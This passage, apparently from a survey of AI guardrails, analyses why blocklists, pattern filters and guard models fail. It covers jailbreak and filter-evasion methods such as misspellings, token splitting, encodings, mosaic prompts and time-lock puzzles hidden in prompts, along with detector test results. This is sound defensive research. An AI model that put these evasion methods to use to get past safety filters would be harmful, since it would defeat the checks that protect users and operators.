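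A proof also needs a precise statement of what is to be proved. For an aircraft network, that could be "the score for 'clear of conflict' stays below this number", but there is no such formula for "the answer doesn't reveal how the novel ends". An operator could train a second network to recognise endings and try to prove that the assistant never triggers it, but every mistake in the second network would carry over to the proof.

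Recent progress in verifying transformers, the type of network behind most language models, remains narrow. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) verified one skill, closing quotation marks, at the scale of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. It verified a specially constructed component, not the mechanism that GPT-2 had learned. The guarantee holds on a declared set of inputs, and the paper includes a counterexample from outside that set. The guarantee also applies to a version of the model that computes with exact fractions. The paper doesn't claim that this version matches every hardware calculation bit for bit, so the proof doesn't cover the rounding that makes results vary on ordinary servers.

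### Guarantees for small changes

Verification becomes much easier if it covers only certain changes to a prompt. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) considers attackers who add tokens to a harmful request to hide it from a filter that would normally catch it. Its method, erase-and-check, removes tokens and runs the filter again on what is left.

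Suppose the bookshop's filter catches "Tell me how the novel ends", and an attacker adds up to 20 tokens of nonsense after it. The method checks the full prompt, then the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to 20. One of these versions must be the original request, which the filter catches. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible endings of 20 tokens, and the method is guaranteed to catch the request with any of them in only 21 checks. This kind of attack can therefore be blocked without listing every possible ending, which would be infeasible.

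The method's guaranteed detection rate equals the filter's own detection rate. It was certain to catch 92% of 520 harmful requests with Llama 2 as the filter, and all 120 in a test set with DistilBERT, a small trained classifier. A perfect score on 120 random requests is still compatible with a miss rate of up to about 2.5%. The method let through 97% of harmless prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT.

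The amount of computation depends on where the attacker can put the extra tokens. If they form one block anywhere in the prompt, the method must try each possible position and length. With DistilBERT and blocks of up to 30 tokens, this took about 0.3 seconds per prompt. If the tokens can be scattered, the method must try every combination of tokens. A 20-token prompt has 60,460 versions with up to six tokens missing.

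| Scattered tokens covered | Time per prompt | Harmless prompts let through |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 seconds | 100% |
| 2 | 0.32 seconds | 100% |
| 4 | 4.59 seconds | 100% |
| 6 | 28.11 seconds | 99.2% |

More checks also make the filter more likely to flag a harmless prompt. Llama 2's accuracy on harmless prompts fell noticeably faster when the extra block could appear anywhere than when it could only come at the end.

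The guarantee does not cover rewording. If an attacker asks whether the heroine makes it to the final chapter, erasing words from the question cannot produce "Tell me how the novel ends", so the filter will block the question only if it already recognises it. Erase-and-check therefore covers the many inputs made by adding text to a recognised prompt, but the 390,625 fluent wordings still have to be checked.

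A majority vote over randomly altered copies of a prompt can also carry a guarantee. SmoothLLM, a defence of this type, based its guarantee on the assumption that an attack always fails once a certain number of characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds in practice. In its tests, attacks became gradually less successful as more characters changed, with no sharp threshold. It uses the weaker assumption that an attack fails with at least a stated probability, and derives a probabilistic guarantee from that. The operator must estimate this probability from known attacks, and it may not hold for a new one. A plainly worded request is likely to be hard to stop this way, since a sentence with a few wrong letters is usually still understandable.

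Researchers were still working on the foundations of these guarantees in 2026. Similar guarantees for images rely on adding a small amount of continuous noise to every pixel, but *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that this doesn't carry over to tokens, because there is nothing halfway between two words. It proposes randomly removing parts of the user's text while leaving the operator's instructions unchanged. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) gives a general analysis of defences that alter a prompt and combine the results, and claims that its version also works against attackers who adapt to it. Certificates of this kind cover only a defined set of changes to a prompt, which is much narrower than the range of things a person might write.

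### Estimating what nobody has checked

An operator who cannot check every prompt can test a random sample. If a share f of prompts causes a failure, the chance that n random tests all pass is (1 − f)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when f is about 3/n. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the operator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.3%. At a million requests a day, a rate just under that limit would mean almost 3,000 failures daily.

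In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) learn more from a test that finds no failures. A model that samples its outputs may refuse a request but still have had a small chance of complying. They measure this chance for each request and study how the highest values grow as the number of requests increases.

Their method assumes that each tenfold increase in the number of requests, n, multiplies −log p by the same factor, where p is the chance of a harmful answer to the riskiest request expected among those n. The figures below are invented to show the calculation. The first two rows stand for measurements, and the rest are calculated from them using a factor of two-thirds.

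| Number of requests | −log₁₀ p | Chance of harm from the riskiest request |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.00 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4.00 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 |

An operator who tested 1,000 requests would probably have seen no failure, yet the trend predicts a request that fails once in 60 tries. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten riskiest requests in the sample. They tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous substances, using two Claude models and the base models behind them. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

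Forecasts of the single riskiest request were less accurate over the full range of sample sizes. They fell within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and the average error was a factor of about 50. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Low forecasts matter most to an operator because they make a model look safer than it is.

This method can still be used with greedy decoding, even though each prompt then either always produces the harmful answer or never does. The model still computes probabilities before picking the top token, and an operator with access to them can calculate the probability of a particular harmful answer. If it is above one half, every token in the answer must also have a probability above one half given the tokens before it, so greedy decoding is certain to produce the answer. The share of prompts above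 one half, which the same trend can forecast, is therefore a minimum for the share that makes the deterministic model fail. The real share may be higher, because a token can rank first with a much lower probability, and the same harmful content can be worded differently.

All these estimates assume that future requests come from the same source as the sample. Jones and colleagues tested attackers who don't adapt, using prompts that a language model generated from fixed instructions. Someone who studies each refusal and changes the next prompt draws from a different source, and may need only a few dozen tries to find a failure that was forecast to occur once in a million.

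## Why do lists of banned words and tokens miss so much?

The case against blocklists depends on whether a simple rule can separate dangerous prompts from ordinary ones. The simplest rules forbid certain tokens, words or patterns, or reject text to which a language model assigns low probability. Websites used word filters long before chatbots became popular, so it is well documented that such rules let some forbidden text through and block some innocent text.

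### Banning a token

Token masking acts on the model's answer while the model writes it. Suppose the bookshop wants to stop its assistant from using the word "ending". At each step, the server sets the banned token's logit to minus infinity. The token's probability becomes exactly zero, and the other probabilities grow in proportion.

Masking a word often shifts its probability to another word with the same meaning. After "The novel has a happy", the assistant might give "ending" a probability of 80%, "conclusion" 15% and "finale" 5%. With "ending" masked, "conclusion" rises to 75% and "finale" to 25%. Greedy decoding then picks "conclusion", and the customer learns just as much.

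Even the banned word can get through, because the mask compares token numbers and ignores spelling. A word of n letters has n − 1 gaps, and each gap may or may not separate two tokens. If the vocabulary contains every piece, there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways to split the word into tokens. "End" has four: end, e·nd, en·d and e·n·d. "Ending" has 2⁵ = 32, so a ban on the single token "ending" leaves up to 31 others. The real number is usually lower, since few vocabularies contain pieces like "ndin".

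The operator could ban more tokens. If tokens never cross the edge of a word, every way of writing "ending" starts with e, en, end, endi, endin or ending, so masking those six tokens blocks all 32 ways. But then the assistant also can't write "end", or any other word that can only begin with one of those tokens. Many vocabularies also have separate tokens for a word with a capital letter or a space in front, and the operator would have to ban those too.

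Checking the text works better than checking the tokens. At each step, the server can join the tokens written so far and mask only those that would complete the banned word next. One entry then covers every way of splitting the word into tokens, although "conclusion" still gets through.

How a prompt is split into tokens matters too. *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) showed that models still understand text split in non-standard ways, but that their safety training works less reliably on it. A server can prevent this by turning the prompt back into text and running the standard tokenizer again. A service that accepts only text does this automatically, but people who run an open model themselves can skip the step. Re-tokenizing doesn't change the wording, though, so "Does the heroine make it to the final chapter?" remains the same question.

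### Matching strings and patterns

A string filter searches the text for a listed sequence of characters. The bookshop's entry "ending" catches "What is the ending?", but it also catches "Are you sending my order today?" If the shop requires a whole-word match, the filter correctly allows "sending" but misses "endings".

Capital letters, accents, stray punctuation and lookalike characters from other alphabets also prevent an exact match, though a human reader hardly notices them. Developers usually normalise the text before checking it by converting it to lower case, replacing unusual characters with plain ones and deleting punctuation. Each step discards information and can create false matches. For example, a filter that deletes spaces to catch words with gaps in them will find "ending" in "a weekend in Greece".

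A single regular expression can describe many strings. For example, the pattern `how (the|this) (novel|book|story) (ends|finishes)`, where the bar means "or", matches 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 phrases. It is short, and an engineer can tell exactly what it covers. But it also matches "I already know how this story ends, so do you have the sequel?", and it misses the question about the heroine. The operator can add a pattern for each reported paraphrase, but only after that paraphrase has worked at least once.

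### Rejecting improbable text

Some attacks consist of gibberish that a computer search has found, which no word list is likely to contain. A perplexity filter targets these attacks by using a language model to measure how surprising a text is. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i after reading the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20, as if the model had faced 20 equally likely choices each time. The filter rejects any text above a threshold set by the operator.

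A filter based on average perplexity can stop gibberish without listing it, but a fluent paraphrase is no more surprising than an ordinary customer's question. Averaging can also hide a short stretch of gibberish in a long message. If 200 ordinary tokens have a perplexity of 20 and ten strange ones have a perplexity of 10,000, the whole message has a perplexity of only about 27.

One fix is to score short stretches of text separately, so that the ten strange tokens stand out. But order numbers, ISBNs, unusual names, poetry, bad spelling and languages that were rare in the scoring model's training data then stand out too. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) proposes treating the token-by-token scores as a signal and looking for sudden spikes, but has not yet built this filter.

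### Spelling changes and hate speech

In early 2017, Google and its sister company Jigsaw launched Perspective, a service that scores how "toxic" a comment is. Perspective is a trained model, not a word list, but at first it relied heavily on individual words. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) took nine sample comments from Perspective's own website and slightly altered the spelling of the insults. The toxicity scores, which had ranged from 79% to 91%, fell to between 2% and 20%.

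The researchers also negated the original comments, for example by changing "It's stupid and wrong" to "It's not stupid and wrong". The negated comments still scored between 65% and 84%, all far higher than any of the disguised insults. Nine comments are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the researchers could keep trying spellings until one worked. But a spelling that worked in one comment tended to work in others, so an attacker could reuse it.

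Hosseini and colleagues suggested a spelling checker as a fix, but warned that it might cause more false alarms. They doubted that anyone could train a model on every variant of every word. They also suggested temporarily blocking users who repeatedly fail to get past the filter.

Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues ran a larger test in *All You Need is "Love"* (2018). They rebuilt seven hate-speech detectors from earlier papers and applied six automatic changes to hateful comments. Five of the detectors process text as words and two as short runs of characters. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of hate speech that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that catches nothing scores 0.

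| Change to the comment | Five word-based detectors | Two character-based detectors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 to 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Typing errors | 0.23 to 0.40 | 0.55 to 0.60 |
| Digits in place of letters | 0.00 to 0.19 | 0.59 to 0.61 |
| Extra spaces | 0.04 to 0.43 | 0.75 |
| No spaces | 0.00 to 0.01 | 0.54 to 0.56 |
| Common words added | 0.04 to 0.64 | 0.48 to 0.50 |
| Words typical of harmless comments added | 0.01 to 0.50 | 0.47 to 0.48 |

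The word-based detectors give the same "unknown" label to every word they have not learned, so an altered insult looks like any other unfamiliar word. Removing the spaces turns a whole comment into one unknown word. The character-based detectors do better because most familiar sequences of letters remain intact.

Some repairs worked better than others. On comments with typing errors, a spelling checker raised one word-based detector's score from 0.27 to 0.68, close to its original 0.76, but raised another's only from 0.23 to 0.43, compared with an original 0.69. For the character-based detectors, deleting all spaces in both training and use removed the effect of word-boundary changes and lowered their scores by at most 0.03.

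Attackers can exploit a different weakness by adding words. Gröndahl and colleagues point out that adding hateful text to a harmless comment makes it hateful, but a hateful comment may still be hateful after harmless text is added. A score that weighs good words against bad ones treats the two cases alike. A perplexity score for a whole message has a similar fault, because ordinary tokens can outweigh strange ones.

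Google had improved Perspective by the time of this test, and the altered comments from 2017 now scored between 38% and 94%. But combining two changes lowered all nine comments to 37% or less, and Perspective considered any comment below 40% unlikely to be toxic. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) reported great improvement since the launch, but *Critical Perspectives* (Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins, 2023) still found "troubling shortcomings" after another update. Researchers kept finding other weaknesses, even though Google could repair each one they published.

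People can evade a blocklist without a computer search. *Identifying Different Layers of Online Misogyny* (2022) describes a 2015 study of political activists in China who got around keyword censorship on the social network Weibo by using homophones, words that sound like the censored ones but are written with different characters. Their readers could work out what they meant. A censor can add the homophones to the list, but they are ordinary words with their own meanings, so the list will then block unrelated posts.

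### A list of concepts

The image generator Stable Diffusion came with a filter that checked the pictures it generated. A model called CLIP converted each picture into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. CLIP's developers had trained it to give pictures and their captions similar vectors. The filter blacked out a picture if its vector was too similar to any of 17 stored vectors, each standing for a forbidden concept. Misspelling a word in the prompt does not defeat this kind of check, because the check depends on what the picture shows.

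The developers released the 17 vectors without the phrases they encoded. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) recovered 15 of the phrases exactly and found very close matches for the other two. All 17 concerned sexual content. The filter also became stricter when a picture resembled any of three additional concepts, all depictions of children. No entry covered violence, so the filter let violent pictures through.

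The filter also missed some sexual pictures. It represents the whole picture as a single vector, so many unrelated details reduce the forbidden part's influence on the comparison. Rando and colleagues suggested checking parts of the picture separately, which is like scoring a text in short stretches.

Stable Diffusion's team said it hid the words to spare users explicit language. Rando and colleagues objected that this had kept people building on Stable Diffusion from learning what the filter didn't cover and adding their own checks. The secrecy did little to protect the list, because someone who guesses a likely word can compute its vector and compare it with the stored ones.

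### Prompt filters in 2026

Munirathinam, an independent researcher, tested pattern matching against prompt injection using prompt-shield, a tool he develops. The table shows the results for the tool's 26 basic detectors, without its trained classifier or newer methods.

| Test set | Attacks caught | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LLMail-Inject, mostly direct commands to override instructions | 978 of 1,000 | None included |
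| deepset, mostly paraphrased attacks | 1 of 60 | 0 of 56 |
| NotInject, harmless prompts with suspicious vocabulary | None included | 3 of 339 |
| AgentDojo, tasks for assistants that use tools | 17 of 35 | 11 of 97 |
| AgentHarm, harmful and harmless tasks | 44 of 176 | 56 of 176 |

The patterns caught 97.8% of the attacks in one set and 1.7% in another, mainly because the two sets were worded differently. In AgentHarm, the patterns flagged harmless tasks more often than harmful ones. AgentHarm tests whether an assistant carries out harmful tasks, so its harmful prompts need not contain injections. The many false alarms still matter, because the harmless tasks resemble administrative work a real assistant might do.

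On 8,276 attacks from three other published collections, the patterns caught 63.0%. They caught about 99% of attacks that try to extract private data and about 92% of those that openly tell a model to ignore its instructions, but only about 37% of those in which the planted instruction looked like an ordinary task. Munirathinam concludes that pattern matching has a structural ceiling of 35% to 45% on this last group. The results support a weaker conclusion, because the rates ranged from 11.7% to 75.4% across different types and all came from one set of patterns.

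To catch paraphrases, Munirathinam borrowed a method biologists use to compare genetic sequences. It lines up a prompt with stored attack phrases. An identical word adds three points, a listed synonym adds two, and a mismatch or a gap subtracts one. The best-matching stretch determines the score.

Suppose the bookshop stores "tell me how the novel ends", which scores 18 against itself, and lists two pairs of synonyms, "tell" and "show", and "novel" and "story". "Show me how this story ends" scores 2 + 3 + 3 − 1 + 2 + 3 = 12. "Tell me how the returns policy works" also scores 12, because its first four words match exactly. Any threshold that blocks the question about the story therefore also blocks the one about returns.

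The real detector showed a similar trade-off. In the deepset test, it caught 14 of 60 paraphrased attacks, up from 1, and flagged none of the 56 harmless prompts, but false alarms on NotInject rose from 3 to 13 of 339. Munirathinam then rewrote 20 attacks using synonyms missing from the detector's public list. The detector had caught 19 of the originals but caught none of the rewrites. The sample is small, and choosing unlisted words made the result almost inevitable, but an attacker can read the list and choose words the same way.

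### What word lists block by mistake

Innocent text often contains forbidden words. Gröndahl and colleagues found that adding a swear word to "You are great" raised its toxicity score on Perspective from 3% to 82%. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* traces other false alarms to Perspective's training data, in which most comments that mentioned a race, religion or gender were toxic, so the model learned to associate the terms themselves with toxicity. In *Machine Learning Suites for Online Toxicity Detection* (2018), an apology posted on Twitter scored 77%, perhaps because it contained the word "suck".

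Stable Diffusion's filter blocked 8 of 15 harmless pictures of one politician jumping into a pool in a swimsuit. When Rando and colleagues put other people in the same prompt, the filter blocked none of the pictures. CLIP apparently represented pictures of that politician as similar to one of the forbidden concepts.

The largest measurement comes from C4, a collection of English web pages used to train language models. Its creators deleted every page containing any word on a public list of "bad" words, originally meant to keep them out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the collection without this step and compared the two versions in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*.

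The list had removed about 30 million of 395 million pages, or 8%. Those pages contained 42 billion of the 198 billion tokens, or 21%, so they averaged about 1,400 tokens each, compared with 430 for the others. A rule that rejects a whole text for a single word is more likely to reject long texts. If one word in 10,000 of ordinary writing is on the list, a text of 430 words has about a 4% chance of containing a listed word, and a text of 1,400 words has about a 13% chance.

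Dodge and colleagues sorted a random sample of 100,000 deleted pages into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 groups, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics.

The list also removed some dialects of English more than others. Dodge and colleagues used a statistical model to assign each page to the dialect it most resembled. The list removed 42% of the pages assigned to African American English and 32% of those assigned to Hispanic-aligned English, but 6.2% of those assigned to White-aligned English. These figures are estimates, because the model was trained on Twitter posts and classifies the text, not the author. The list was also more likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation. In a hand-checked sample of removed pages, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were not offensive or sexual.

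Dodge and colleagues advise against using word lists to filter collections of training text. They argue that hateful text often contains no listed words, and that the meaning of a listed word depends on who uses it and where. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) makes the opposite choice, preferring to catch more harmful sites even though its list would include many harmless ones. Losing a harmless page does little harm to a huge collection, unless the losses are concentrated in one community's writing. A mistaken block matters more to the bookshop's customer, who has only one question and notices at once when the assistant refuses to answer it.

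### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off with an error message when it was about to write certain people's names. The best-known was "David Mayer". OpenAI removed the block on this name and said one of its tools had flagged it by mistake. Some other names belonged to people who had objected to false statements ChatGPT had made about them. The sudden stops suggested that a fixed string filter was checking the output.

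Such a filter affects everyone who shares a listed name, and it lets outsiders interrupt the service. Someone who knew a listed name could put it on a web page, and ChatGPT would stop if it repeated the name while summarising the page. If the bookshop's assistant stops whenever it is about to write "ending", a reviewer could interrupt it just by using that word in a review it is likely to quote.

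This kind of attack deliberately triggers a false positive, and a fixed list makes the attack reliable. The operator can limit the damage by omitting the flagged sentence and continuing with the rest of the answer.

### Enumerating badness

Computer security experts had criticised blocklists long before language models. In *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (Ranum, 2005), the firewall designer Marcus Ranum ranked "Enumerating Badness", the practice of listing known threats and blocking them, second. He ranked "Default Permit", the practice of allowing everything that isn't forbidden, first. Ranum argued that this approach puts defenders in an arms race with attackers and leaves them vulnerable to any threat not yet on the list.

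His alternative was "Default Deny", listing what is allowed and refusing the rest. In a passage quoted by Tech for Nonprofits (2005), he wrote that a typical antivirus program recognised more than 75,000 viruses, while his own computer had only about 30 legitimate programs, which were easier to keep track of.

This comparison works because the list of good things is short. A bookshop's customers can phrase harmless questions in as many ways as they can ask for the ending of a novel. If the shop allowed only 30 approved questions, its assistant would be little more than a menu. Ranum's criticism of blocklists therefore applies to prompts, but his remedy is hard to apply to them. It suits the actions an assistant may take, such as looking up an order or escalating a case, because an operator can list them all.

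### What lists do well

Defenders of blocklists can accept much of this criticism. The programming blog Coding Horror, summarising Ranum's essay, calls blocklists acceptable "in helper roles for spot fixes" but fatally flawed as the main defence. They have considerable advantages in the helper role.

Lists are fast and take little computing power. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports that web addresses for RefinedWeb, a collection of web text for training language models, were checked against a list of 4.6 million blocked domains and scored for suspicious words before any processing that needed a lot of computing power. Munirathinam's main set of tests ran about 8,000 checks in roughly four minutes, or 0.03 seconds per check.

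Word lists are also easy to audit. When a list blocks a prompt, the operator can find the responsible entry, see why it matched and delete it if necessary. Dodge and colleagues could measure the damage to C4 because the list was public and anyone could rerun the filtering with and without it. Stable Diffusion's filter was much harder to inspect this way because it used vectors.

Finally, many people who misuse a model don't invent new wordings. They copy a prompt that worked for someone else, and a pattern can stop it with almost no computation. The 978 direct attacks caught in the LLMail-Inject test show how well this can work when attackers use familiar phrases. Fewer would be caught if attackers learned which phrases to avoid.

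How much a list's mistakes matter depends on what the operator does after a match. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, and a list catches 63% of attacks but also flags 1% of harmless prompts. Out of a million prompts, it flags 630 attacks and 9,990 harmless prompts, so 94% of the flagged prompts are harmless. Refusing them all would annoy the customers who sent the harmless ones. If the operator instead sends the flagged prompts to a guard model, that model reads about 1% of the traffic, and most of those customers may notice only a short delay. But the guard model never checks the 370 attacks that the list missed.

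## What do the impossibility proofs about filters show?

A guard model that classified prompts by meaning might avoid the failures of word lists and patterns. It would detect "Does the heroine make it to the final chapter?" without a list of paraphrases. Several groups of researchers have tried to prove that even a filter like this must sometimes fail. Their proofs are relevant to the premise that no rule requiring little computation can separate dangerous prompts from ordinary ones, but each relies on assumptions about the model, the filter or the attacker.

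### Judging what a program does

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, define censorship as a function that turns every string into a permitted one. If P is the set of permitted strings, then

f(x) = x if x is in P, and f(x) = x′ otherwise,

where x′ is a permitted replacement such as "I am unable to answer". The definition covers both input and output filters. P may depend on form, such as whether a text contains a listed word, or on meaning, such as whether it reveals an ending. Glukhov and colleagues call filtering by meaning "semantic censorship".

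Some texts are computer programs, and an operator may want to judge a program by what it does when it runs. Rice's theorem (1953) shows that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly tell, for every program, whether it has that property.

Suppose the bookshop's assistant can write programs, and the shop wants to block any program that would print the novel's ending. A perfect checker for this can't exist, because it could be used to tell whether any program Q ever finishes. Someone could silence Q's output and add a line that prints the ending once Q has finished. The new program would then print the ending if and only if Q finishes. No algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it finishes, because someone could write a program that runs the algorithm on itself and then does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts.

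The theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues accept in *Position* (2024), the published version of their paper, that it "does not technically apply" to real systems, whose inputs, outputs and memory are limited. A program with m bits of memory and no outside input has at most 2ᵐ states, so if it runs for more steps than that, it is repeating itself and will never finish. A checker could therefore determine in principle whether the program will finish, but a single kilobyte of memory allows 2⁸¹⁹² states, or about 10²⁴⁶⁶, which is too many to check in practice. The obstacle for real systems is the amount of computation, which Rice's theorem doesn't measure.

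*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows that if a model can produce every finite string, an error-free output filter exists if and only if some algorithm can decide whether a string breaks the policy. If no algorithm can, every filter misjudges infinitely many strings.

The proofs don't show that the filter is often wrong. It could be right about every text under a million words and wrong only about longer ones that nobody will ever read. Amer and colleagues therefore recommend that people writing a rule about meaning or effect specify the error rate they will tolerate, the pattern of use and the adversary, instead of promising that something will never happen.

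### Permit everything or nothing

Glukhov and colleagues also proved a theorem for texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can answer in any code the user describes, where a code is a reversible transformation that turns each string into exactly one string. It also assumes that a filter that forbids a string must forbid the coded version whenever the user may know the code, because the user learns the same thing from both. An output filter that can't tell which codes the user knows must then permit every string or none.

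Four strings are enough to show why. Suppose the bookshop starts with this division:

| Label | String | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A | "We open at nine." | Permitted |
| B | "We close at five." | Permitted |
| C | "The heroine lives." | Forbidden |
| D | "The heroine dies." | Forbidden |

A customer tells the assistant to use a code that swaps A with C and B with D. If the heroine lives, the assistant writes "We open at nine", and the customer knows what it means. The filter receives only a sentence about opening hours. Since the filter forbids C and D, consistency requires it to forbid A and B as well, which leaves nothing the assistant may write. If the shop permits A and B instead, it must also permit C and D.

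With this code alone, the filter could still permit A and C while forbidding B and D. But the customer might know a different code that swaps A with B, and then the filter would have to forbid A too. Any division with at least one string on each side fails in this way, because some code swaps a permitted string with a forbidden one. Of the 16 ways to divide four strings, only "permit all" and "forbid all" work. The same argument applies to any larger number of strings.

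One objection is that models can't follow every transformation. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge this, and the 2023 version of their paper notes that language models often make arithmetic mistakes. They expect the assumption that models can follow transformations to become more realistic as models gain tools such as code interpreters, which can apply a transformation exactly. In one of their examples, GPT-4 Turbo returned unsafe answers in encoded form, and other models did not recognise them as harmful.

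The proof needs only simple codes that swap two sentences, and a model could easily follow them. But to describe such a swap, the customer has to write the forbidden sentence in the prompt, where an input filter can check it. The theorem covers only filters that check the output alone, and Glukhov and colleagues say it would not apply to a filter that checks the prompt and the answer together.

Attackers also don't usually know in advance which answers a filter permits, so they are more likely to use a general-purpose encoding than a list of swaps. Encoded text often looks nothing like ordinary language, and a filter may reject text it can't decode. This causes more false alarms, as a perplexity filter does, and it doesn't work against a code made of ordinary sentences.

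The consistency requirement is also stricter than most operators need. A bookshop can allow "We open at nine" and accept the small risk that somebody will use it as a code. The theorem rules out certainty about what a reader will learn from an answer, but it doesn't establish how often filters fail.

### Permitted parts of a forbidden whole

An attacker doesn't need a code if several harmless answers together reveal a forbidden one. Glukhov and colleagues call this a mosaic prompt. Suppose the bookshop's assistant must never name the murderer in a detective novel, but may describe what the characters do. A customer opens five separate conversations and asks in each where one of the five suspects was on the night of the murder. Four have a solid alibi. Each answer is an ordinary plot detail, but together they identify the murderer.

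A filter that checks one conversation at a time can't detect the pattern, and the customer could also spread the questions over several accounts or several companies' models. The method works only if the attacker knows how to combine the parts. For example, an assistant that is allowed to write every letter of the alphabet can supply all the parts of the novel's last page, but only someone who already knows the page could put them in order.

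In the extreme case, the filter permits only two answers, "yes" and "no". Three answers can distinguish 2³ = 8 possibilities, more than enough for five suspects. A user could also ask about a hidden text one bit at a time. At eight bits per character, 1,000 characters would take 8,000 questions. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that an output filter can rule out leaks of this kind only by permitting a single answer. Their argument assumes the input filter lets the questions through and the model answers them correctly.

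### Too little time to check

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), Ball, Gluch and colleagues used cryptography to study a different obstacle, which is that a correct filter may exist but take too long to run. They presented the final version at a 2026 conference as *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*.

In the main theorem, an input filter reads each prompt and either passes it to a more powerful model or rejects it. The filter's developers may try prompts on the model during training, but the filter can't access the model's weights when it is in use. It must accept nearly all prompts from an innocent prompt generator, which represents honest users. This condition rules out a filter that rejects everything.

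The proofs also assume that the filter is much faster than the model. This is often true in practice, because a large filter adds cost and delay. Ball and colleagues point out that Llama Guard 4, a guard model from Meta, has about 12 billion weights, far fewer than they expect the largest commercial models to have.

The formal theorem covers only filters that use far less computation than the model. If the model takes t steps per token, the filter must take far fewer than t^ε steps, where ε is some fixed number between 0 and 1. If ε were one half and the model took a trillion steps, the limit would be about a million. A filter with a tenth of the model's computing power would be well above that limit, so the theorem wouldn't apply to it. Ball and colleagues go further than their proof when they conclude that resources for safety "must match or exceed" those for capability.

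The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner introduced in 1996. Anyone can make such a puzzle quickly, but others can solve it only through a long calculation. Each step of the calculation depends on the result of the previous one, so using more computers doesn't help. No one has proved that solving the puzzle must take this long, but cryptographers have studied the underlying problem for decades without finding a shortcut.

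An attacker locks a forbidden request in such a puzzle, which looks like a string of random numbers. The attacker then uses the puzzle to make the many arbitrary choices involved in writing an ordinary prompt, such as which of the 390,625 wordings of the bookshop question to use. The resulting prompt reads like any other. A specially built model can recover the puzzle from the wording, open it and follow the hidden request. The filter doesn't have time to open the puzzle, so it can barely do better than guess whether the prompt is innocent.

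This explains why the theorem requires innocent prompts to vary widely. Choosing one of 390,625 wordings conveys less than 19 bits, far too few to hold a secure puzzle.

### One special model, or every model?

The theorem proves that for every innocent prompt generator and every ordinary model, there exist an attacker's prompt generator and a modified model such that every sufficiently fast filter fails. The order of "for every" and "there exist" matters because it means the same attacker's generator and modified model make all such filters fail.

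A single modified model therefore defeats all the fast filters at once. This is stronger than proving that each fast filter fails on some model, since an operator could still switch to another fast filter if only that were true. But it is much weaker than proving that fast filters fail on every model, which would cover the products people use today.

In *Lecture 18*, their notes on a lecture by Greg Gluch, one of the paper's authors, Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) explain that the modified model is a new wrapper around the ordinary one and that the theorem doesn't show that an arbitrary deployed model is vulnerable. The Quanta Magazine headline *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* omits this limitation.

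In the 2025 version of the paper, Ball and colleagues concede that the modified model may be contrived, but argue that a filter built without access to a model's internals has to work for every possible model, including strange ones. They also point out that a flaw in Ethereum's smart contracts seemed contrived until someone used it in 2016 to steal over $60 million.

This reply is strongest for a regulator who must certify a company's model without seeing its weights. An operator who has good reason to trust the developer needs to know whether ordinary models behave similarly. Some evidence suggests that they do. Quanta Magazine reports that Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues hid requests in a simple puzzle, which the filters on Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok let through and the models then solved. Fairoze told the magazine that the attack used no cryptography, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that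 its prompts look innocent, and a filter might learn to recognise such puzzles.

### When the answer hides the harm

Unlike the theorem about input filters, the theorem about output filters covers a filter that sees both the prompt and the answer and may have more computing power than the model. This filter fails because the harm becomes apparent only later, through a process in the outside world that can take far longer than any filter. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients.

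In the proof, the modified model hides a time-lock puzzle in the choices it makes while writing its answer. The puzzle is too hard for either the model or the filter to open, and the proof defines an answer as harmful based on what the puzzle contains. The theorem therefore shows that such a model and such a measure of harm exist, but not that any particular kind of harm is this hard to detect.

Ball and colleagues accept that output filters are easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. The bookshop is closer to this case, because any reader can tell when an answer plainly reveals the ending. The theorem fits the business plan better, since even an expert might not foresee the plan's consequences.

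### Testing two guard models

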